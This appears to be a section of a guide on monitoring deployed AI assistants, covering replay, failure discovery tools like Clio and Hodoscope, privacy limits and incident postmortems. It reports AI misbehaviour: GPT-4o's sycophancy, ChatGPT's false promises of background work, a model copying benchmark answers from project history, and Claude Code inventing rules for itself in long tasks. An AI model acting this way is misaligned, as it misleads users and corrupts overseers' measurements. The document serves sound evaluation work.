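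Replay also misses very rare failures and problems caused by new requests, later provider updates or faults in the live order database. OpenAI puts the detection limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and still uses adversarial tests for rarer dangers. A replay of 1,000 of the shop's conversations would miss failures much more common than that, so curated cases are a more efficient way to test for rare but serious ones.

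Replay also depends on live data and live scoring. It needs a supply of recent live conversations, and only live scoring can show whether its forecasts were right. A shop that can run only one of the two methods should choose live scoring, because replay alone would leave it with unchecked forecasts and no warning of changes between releases. Once live scoring is running, replay takes little extra work, since the shop already has the conversations, the judge and the rubric. Before a release, it can run its curated cases, replay about 1,000 recent conversations with both versions, and hold the new version back if either result is clearly worse. If both are acceptable, it can release the new version to 5% of customers and compare the live failure rate with the forecast.

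## Finding unknown kinds of failure in live conversations

A rubric with fixed criteria measures only failures that somebody has already named. Suppose the shop's assistant starts telling customers that a colleague will call them back today, but no employee receives the request. If the rubric covers only prices, policies and politeness, the judge may pass all of these conversations, and the false promises could double every week without changing the score.

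To find such a failure, the shop has to start with conversations instead of criteria. It selects conversations in which something may have gone wrong, such as those where the customer became annoyed. A model reads each one and describes what the assistant did wrong, if anything. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings, and people read conversations from each group to decide whether the failure is real. If it is, the shop writes a criterion for it and tracks how often it occurs.

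### Searching for unhappy users

OpenAI has looked for unknown kinds of failure in ChatGPT conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models searched past conversations for users whose mood worsened. Without a list of failures to look for, the models considered whether ChatGPT had done something to cause the change, and quoted their evidence. Models then grouped the resulting diagnoses by theme.

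In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but did not make clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, with no backup, and the user replied that all the data was gone. A judge given only the request and the code could easily have missed the mistake. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and deliver the result later, which it could not do. The user waited for hours while ChatGPT gave contradictory progress reports, from which the judge inferred that the promises were false.

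Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The study does not report how common the violations or the mood changes were, so outsiders can't calculate what share of violations a search of these conversations would cover. For example, if the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those and 1% of the rest contained violations, the search would cover only 18% of all violations. The judges may account for part of the doubling, since they may be more likely to flag a violation when the user is annoyed. Human labels on a random sample of both kinds of conversation would help to show whether they are.

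Sheahan also compared judges on a test set that mixed harmless and problematic behaviour, with severity labels from human experts. GPT-5 rated severity more accurately and had a higher F1 score than o3, an older reasoning model, and o3 did better on both measures than the still older o1. F1 is 2PS/(P + S), where S is the judge's sensitivity and P is its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Most of the gain came from higher sensitivity.

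The test set contained a larger share of failures than live traffic does, which raises precision. Most of the flags from the example judge in earlier sections were false when 1% of conversations failed. If half of the conversations failed, the same judge would have a precision of 96%. The F1 scores therefore don't show what share of flags would be correct in live use.

To check the whole method, Sheahan compared the diagnoses for three models whose differences users and release notes had already described. GPT-5's problems concerned tone more often than GPT-4o's, which matches complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. GPT-5 also made fewer untrue statements and handled requests that break OpenAI's content rules better. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness. This is good evidence that the judges respond to real differences between models.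 The comparison can't show how many unknown failures the judges miss, because people already knew about all of these differences.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Anthropic system for grouping conversations without staff reading them. A model summarises each conversation in answer to a question, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and uses the k-means algorithm to sort them by meaning into a chosen number of groups. It discards groups with too few users or conversations. A stronger model then reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description. A final check removes any description that contains private information. Processing 100,000 conversations, as many as the shop has in a day, cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

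Groups of conversations can reveal problems that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators found that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation and removed them.

The researchers also used groups to find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. For each group, they compared the classifiers' flag rate with a separate model's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. The classifiers flagged too many requests for help with CVs and too few translations of sexually explicit text. The shop could similarly compare the failure rate measured by its judge with the complaint rate in each group, and have people read the conversations in groups where the two disagree.

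To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. In a manual review of real conversations, 96% of 200 summaries were accurate, and about 3% of conversations were in the wrong group.

These figures measure how well Clio recognises topics, not failures. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings, which the 2024 tests did not cover. A model that has to name a fault in every conversation will find one even when the assistant did well, so the question should allow the answer "nothing notable". Descriptions of groups also tend to exaggerate. For example, a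 correct answer without caveats may end up labelled "overconfidence".

### Comparing one set of runs with another

A newer tool looks for behaviour that is more common in one set of agent runs than in others. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, have a model summarise each tool call without details of the task, then use embeddings to place the summaries on a two-dimensional map. At each point on the map, they calculate

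Δ = density of this set's actions − average density of the other sets' actions

Reviewers start where Δ is large. On Commit0, a coding benchmark, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 showed a cluster of commands that read the project's history. The model was copying the original code from that history instead of writing its own. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. On another benchmark with the same loophole, Claude Opus 4.6 judged such a command to be "a routine investigation step" until the researchers gave it a report of the problem.

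In three tests, reviewers who followed Hodoscope's order would find the first confirmed failure after reviewing 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. All three tests used benchmarks in which one set of runs contained a concentrated failure. The shop could compare a new version of its assistant with the old one this way, but a failure equally common in both would not stand out.

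### Failures that nobody complains about

A search for unhappy users can't find failures that users like, such as GPT-4o's flattery after an April 2025 update, and it may miss failures they never notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. Claude found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of the failed ones the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong.

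That figure is partly a result of short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so never reacted to the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. They also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most were again invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so we can't tell from this test whether users would have noticed the failures.

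The labels are also uncertain. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations when both worked from the same model-written list of signals, but on only 86% when they worked from the conversations alone. The most common type of invisible failure was a conversation that ended abruptly, but satisfied customers may also end conversations abruptly.

Even so, a search that relied on explicit complaints could miss about half of the failures in longer conversations. Sheahan's judges also look for subtle changes in tone and may catch some of these failures, but the shop should still search randomly chosen conversations as well as those with unhappy customers.

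### Failures too rare to form a group

Suppose a failure affects ten of the shop's conversations a day, and the shop ignores groups of fewer than 50. Its 1% sample would take about 500 days to collect 50 cases, while using all of the traffic would take five. Lowering the minimum would also shorten the wait, but people would have more groups to check, and the smaller groups would give their members less privacy.

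A failure can also go unnoticed in a large group. If 2% of refund conversations contain a new fault and the model describes the group from 20 summaries, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 includes it. Grouping conversations by descriptions of their faults instead of their topics makes this less likely. In one of Hodoscope's tests, the suspicious commands made up 2% of one model's actions but still formed a visible cluster.

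Grouping methods are not suited to finding a single disastrous conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for this. If a model also rates the severity of each fault it describes, people can read the most severe cases whether or not they belong to a group.

### From a discovered pattern to a tracked score

Suppose the shop searches 1,000 conversations with annoyed customers and finds the false promise of a call in 40 of them. That 4% does not estimate the rate in all traffic, because the sample was targeted. Even in a random sample, the groups that people notice tend to be larger than usual by chance. Group sizes also depend on how the software draws the boundaries. Anthropic notes that two runs on the same data produce different groups, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is.

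The shop should settle the wording of the new criterion before it draws a fresh random sample to score, because reading examples can change people's criteria. Here, a conversation could fail if the assistant promised a call and the shop's records contain no request for one. If six of 1,000 fresh conversations fail, the estimated rate is 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.3%. The shop also needs to compare the judge's labels on the new criterion with human labels to check for errors.

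OpenAI's list of tracked failures is an example of the last step. Sheahan and Carroll list 19 categories, including calculator hacking and promises of background work like the one in Sheahan's example. OpenAI estimates how often these failures occur in live use from about 200,000 or more conversations per model. Neither study reports whether the search for unhappy users led to any of these categories.

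Adding examples of a new failure to the judge's instructions can make the judge less accurate. Zhong and colleagues gave judges six examples of cheating that Hodoscope had helped them find. GPT-4o-mini's chance of rating a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one rose from 0.619 to 0.684. For the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and the share of cheating runs it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the stronger judge to focus on particular tricks. The shop should test new instructions on labelled conversations before adopting them.

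### Whose conversations are missing

Privacy rules limit which failures these searches can find. Sheahan's study and OpenAI's replay study both left out users who had not let the company use their data to improve its models. The published Clio results cover individual users of Claude's free and paid plans, not business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic also includes some API traffic and drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Some organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from retaining their data remain excluded.

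Excluding conversations from scoring can bias a failure rate by an unknown amount. If the shop isn't allowed to score 30% of its conversations and 4% of the others fail, the overall rate could be from 2.8% to 32.8%. Scoring more of the permitted conversations would not narrow this range. If its privacy terms allow, the shop could compare how often customers in the excluded and permitted groups contact it again about the same order, which doesn't require reading any conversations. Similar repeat-contact rates would make a large difference in failure rates less likely.

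Limits on who may read conversations also make mistakes harder to find. In 2026, Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. They saw only the groups, not the conversations. Some questions that had worked in their tests on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, produced misleading groups on Claude's traffic.

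Removing private details from summaries does not guarantee privacy. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026, *CLIOPATRA*) recovered medical details from up to 65% of artificial target conversations in an attack on a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its live system, and outside auditors could not identify any users from the groups Anthropic published in 2026.

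*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. It adds random noise when it forms groups, counts their members and chooses keywords. A model then writes each group's description from the keywords alone.

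The guarantee removes a great deal of detail. Compared with a similar system without it, Urania preserved 72% of topics at the loosest setting tested (total ε of 16) and 8% at the strictest (total ε of 4). These totals exclude the ε used to build the keyword list. Since e^16 is about nine million, the loosest setting guaranteed almost no privacy. Urania also skips groups that appear too small, so it is likely to miss new and rare failures. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to real requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to learn what people ask for rather than to find failures.

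The shop doesn't have to publish its groups, so it can keep more detail. A few trained reviewers can read conversations from customers who have agreed to this, with names and addresses removed. The shop can show the rest of the staff only the confirmed failures and their rates.

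## Incidents that curated tests missed

On 27 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 produced more errors than usual. Anthropic's status log, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), records a fix six minutes after the first public notice, but not when the errors began. Faults that make answers worse without causing errors have lasted much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed reports on three such incidents, which involved seven harmful changes. Users were exposed to them for between four days and about six weeks.

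### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Results on curated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. It decided that the good results outweighed the testers' unease.

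By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then, users had shared screenshots of the flattery, and one person wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

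The A/B test already scored live outputs, so a larger sample would not have helped. The problem was the choice of scores, which included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. A model trained to earn approval tends to get more of it whether or not its answers improve, so the same ratings could not serve as an independent check.

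A score for sycophancy would have been more likely to catch the problem. One way to produce such a score is to send a sampled request to the model twice, with the user's stated opinion reversed in the second copy, and have a judge check whether the model's assessment also reverses. However, this test compares single replies, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI also blamed its failure to consider how users' interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

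OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. Curated tests did detect a decline in a later update. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its length-adjusted score on HealthBench fell from 50.4 to 48.2. OpenAI released the update despite these results and disclosed them.

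### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual technical detail.

Starting on 5 August, the first fault sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, where the answers were worse. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it did not reach every platform until 18 September.

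The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Users who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change for the last affected model on 2 September. The decline in quality lasted 56.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.1, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

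The third fault came from new token-selection code that Anthropic deployed at about the same time. The code exposed an older error in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The model should choose from its most probable tokens, but this error sometimes excluded the most probable one. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic rolled back the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

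Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding test that checks only the finished program, for example, will pass a run in which the model wrote a stray character and then corrected it. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests.

The stray characters are the easiest of the three faults to detect. Code can flag any reply that contains Thai or Chinese script when the request was in English and did not mention another language. This check takes very little compute, so an operator can run it on every reply. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, but a check before deployment can miss a fault that appears only under live conditions.

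Users of a coding agent from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI saw garbled text, repetition and rare characters in the output of the company's GLM-5 models. Engineers could not reproduce the fault in an ordinary test environment. When they imitated the live system and raised the load, it appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 replies would have about a one-in-three chance of containing a case.

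Zhipu then built a monitor from numbers its servers already produced, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. To save time, a fast component drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects them. The monitor stops a reply when acceptance falls below a threshold, which signals garbled text, or rises above one, which signals repetition. It works without a judge and can act before the user has received the whole reply.

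The compiler error is harder to detect with a quality score because it changed which tokens the model chose without producing one recognisable symptom. The methods described earlier for comparing distributions of answers are better suited to detecting it. The operator would have to send the probes through every type of server under normal load, since a probe sent to an idle server might never run at the batch sizes that triggered the error.

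### How many scores the routing fault required

Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted requests did. Assume that 25% of the affected replies failed, compared with 5% normally. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, the overall failure rate was then

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 25% = 5.16%

The table applies the sample-size formula given earlier.

| Outputs scored | Share affected | Failure rate | Scored outputs needed per window |
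|---|---|---|---|
| All Sonnet 4 requests, from 5 August | 0.8% | 5.16% | 295,000 |
| All Sonnet 4 requests, worst hour | 16% | 8.2% | 940 |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, at their peak | 0.18% | 5.04% | 5.8 million |
| Misrouted requests only | 100% | 25% | 46 |

Scoring 300,000 outputs would cost between about $470 and $15,000 at the judge prices given earlier, which a large developer could afford. But even with a sample that large, a rise of 0.16 percentage points is too small to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation, and a slight change in the judge could also produce it. During the worst hour, 940 scores would have been enough to detect the fault, but by then it had been present for more than three weeks.

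Scoring each server group separately makes the fault much easier to detect. The operator compares short requests on the long-input servers with short requests on the ordinary servers during the same period, so changes in traffic or in the judge affect both groups. The rates to compare are then 25% and 5%, and 46 scores from each group are enough to detect the difference. A uniform sample would also work if each trace recorded which server had handled the request, since about 5,750 scores would include 46 misrouted requests.

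These figures depend on the assumed failure rate. If only 10% of misrouted replies failed, the pooled method would need 4.7 million scores per window at first, and the comparison between groups would need about 430 per group. An operator that monitors 20 server groups also has to correct for the number of comparisons, which raises the requirement from 46 scores to about 90. If the operator scored all traffic on the long-input servers, genuine long requests would dilute the effect. If those requests made up half the traffic and failed 5% of the time, it would need about 140 scores.

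The operator could have found this fault without judging any answers. Short requests should not reach long-input servers, and code can count those that do. At a rate of 0.8%, a sample of 1,000 traces would contain about eight misrouted requests. However, someone has to think of that rule in advance, while comparing failure rates between server groups can also reveal faults that nobody foresaw.

If the instructions a model receives appear in the trace, software can similarly compare them with the approved version on every request. On 7 July 2025, a code change caused the chatbot Grok to follow outdated instructions when it interpreted posts on the social network X. The change was live for 16 hours before the Grok team disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

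### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made in March and April 2026 that worsened Claude Code, its programming agent.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | What Anthropic's checks showed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks |
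| Deletion of old reasoning from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No fault in code reviews, automated tests or use by staff |
| A limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply | 16 April to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

In the first case, the tests had detected a decline. Anthropic accepted it because long reasoning made the program appear frozen, but users later said they preferred better answers to shorter waits. A quality score on live sessions would probably have confirmed the small decline without showing that it mattered so much to users. Their choice of settings did not reveal this either, because most people kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

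The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session faster and cheaper to resume. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn. As the model lost more of this record, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

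A judge that read only one reply might have rated the edit as reasonable. It would have needed the whole session to detect that the model had already tried or rejected that edit. The fault was confined to resumed sessions, so these should be a separate stratum. Because resumed sessions may always involve harder work, the operator can compare them with each other before and after each software update. Code can do part of the scoring by counting repeated tool calls.

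The bug was probably visible in the cost data as well. Each deletion changed the text sent to the model, so the servers could not reuse stored work from the previous turn. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of reused text in resumed sessions might have shown a sudden drop on 26 March.

The word limit caused a smaller decline. Anthropic found it only during the later investigation, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop. If that means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, for example, detecting the drop reliably would take about 2,900 scored tasks per version with separate samples, or fewer if both versions ran the same tasks. A typical curated set of a few hundred cases could easily miss it.

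Long sessions have continued to cause problems. In November 2026, after complaints about machine-learning projects, an Anthropic executive explained that Claude can invent rules for itself during a long task and keep following them after they stop being useful. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic found this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work. The company had no date for a permanent fix. A judge could look for this fault by listing the rules the assistant follows late in a session and checking which ones the user requested.

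A deliberate change caused some of the complaints. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added hidden restrictions that could change the model's answers to some questions about language-model research. It withdrew them after two days, on 10 June, and later called the secrecy a mistake. A business that uses another company's model has to detect deliberate changes the same way as accidental ones, and general probes would have missed this one unless they included questions about language-model research.

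### What users noticed first

User complaints helped uncover all three incidents. People began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, when the routing fault affected fewer than one request in 100. They could notice it because once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later messages were likely to go there too. Under the earlier assumption, 20 replies from that server would contain about five failures instead of one, which a user can easily notice. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message while the fault lasted.

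Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, as the reports became more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status log for the incident, shows that the company announced two of the faults on 9 September and credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate them.

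Complaints are more useful when they carry technical details. In the autumn of 2025, users increasingly complained about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, although the main product figures had not declined. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team linked each report to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. Such a link lets a team compare complaint rates between server groups, much like the scores in the routing example. The team also modelled how hourly user retention varied with hardware, software version and other factors. This analysis and tests on each type of hardware suggested that some older machines performed slightly worse, and the team removed them.

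The same investigation traced replies that switched language mid-sentence to a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Several smaller problems contributed to the complaints, and the investigation found no one large fault that explained them all. People were also using Codex more often and with more complicated setups. Operators should therefore divide complaints by usage and not assume that a rise has a single cause.

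Complaints can also point to habits that no test measures. After users objected to GPT-5.1's overly familiar tone, OpenAI checked the model's live answers for verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common. Much of the increase came from training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. Software could compare the frequency of every word before and after a release, and within each personality, without anyone choosing which words to check. It would also flag many harmless changes, such as words from the week's news.

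Some users build their own monitors. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Claude wrote the analysis, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes to Stella Laurenzo. Between early February and mid-March 2026, the number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. Over 17 days, a script blocked 173 attempts by Claude to stop work too early. The analysis proposes using such corrections as an early warning of declining quality.

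These whole-session scores are promising because code can compute them for every session, but the data do not show that they detected Anthropic's three changes. Reads per edit dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between two consecutive weeks around the start of February, when the user was satisfied with the results, and were down to 2.8 in mid-February, before the first change. The user later ran many more sessions at once, which may have changed both the work and the need to interrupt. The script's earlier count of zero is not a fair baseline because the user wrote the script in response to the new behaviour.

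Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed the explanation that Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning when it began hiding that reasoning from users, saying that hiding it affected only the display. He also pointed to a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to reason, which was closer to the start of the decline than the hiding was. Data from many users would help to distinguish the effects of such a change from those of one person's habits.

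### The promise of continuous evaluation

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised more sensitive tests and better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy.

Tests on production systems send known requests through the live servers, like the probes described earlier. Unlike scoring users' conversations, this allows comparison with reference answers and avoids reading private messages. But if the probes follow the same routes as ordinary requests, only 0.8% of them would have met the routing fault at first, and averaging would have diluted its effect on their score just as much as on a live sample's. Each server group has to be tested and scored separately.

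The three changes in 2026 affected Claude Code and related products. Anthropic immediately confirmed that the underlying servers were unaffected, but it does not explain how, or whether the promised evaluations helped. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. The complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the lost reasoning. Two unrelated experiments had made that bug harder to reproduce inside the company.

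Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending specific feedback or posting reproducible examples. Its new remedies mostly concern checks before or during release. It will have more staff use the same version as customers, run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt, and gradually release changes that might reduce quality. A gradual release would let Anthropic compare live scores for the old and new versions, but its remedies don't mention scoring live conversations.

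### What incident reports leave out

The companies write these reports themselves, and outsiders can check only parts of them. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic had reduced quality because it was short of computing power. Anthropic answered that the problems had specific technical causes and that it does not deliberately degrade its models. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the word limits remained in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. Outsiders cannot settle either dispute from public reports alone.

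The reports include only faults that someone has found. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI released a version of Codex that removed settings some programs need to find fast mathematical libraries. The programs still ran, but one test calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI's investigation at the end of October did not identify this fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes tracing it and reporting the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day.

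The reports also give no count of faults that tests or monitors caught early. If a company's tests stop 95 of every 100 faulty releases, the public will read only about the five that the tests missed. A company whose tests stopped nothing would publish the same kind of report. To estimate how well either method works, outsiders would need to know how many releases each company's tests had blocked, how many real faults its live monitors had found before users complained, and how many of the alarms were false.
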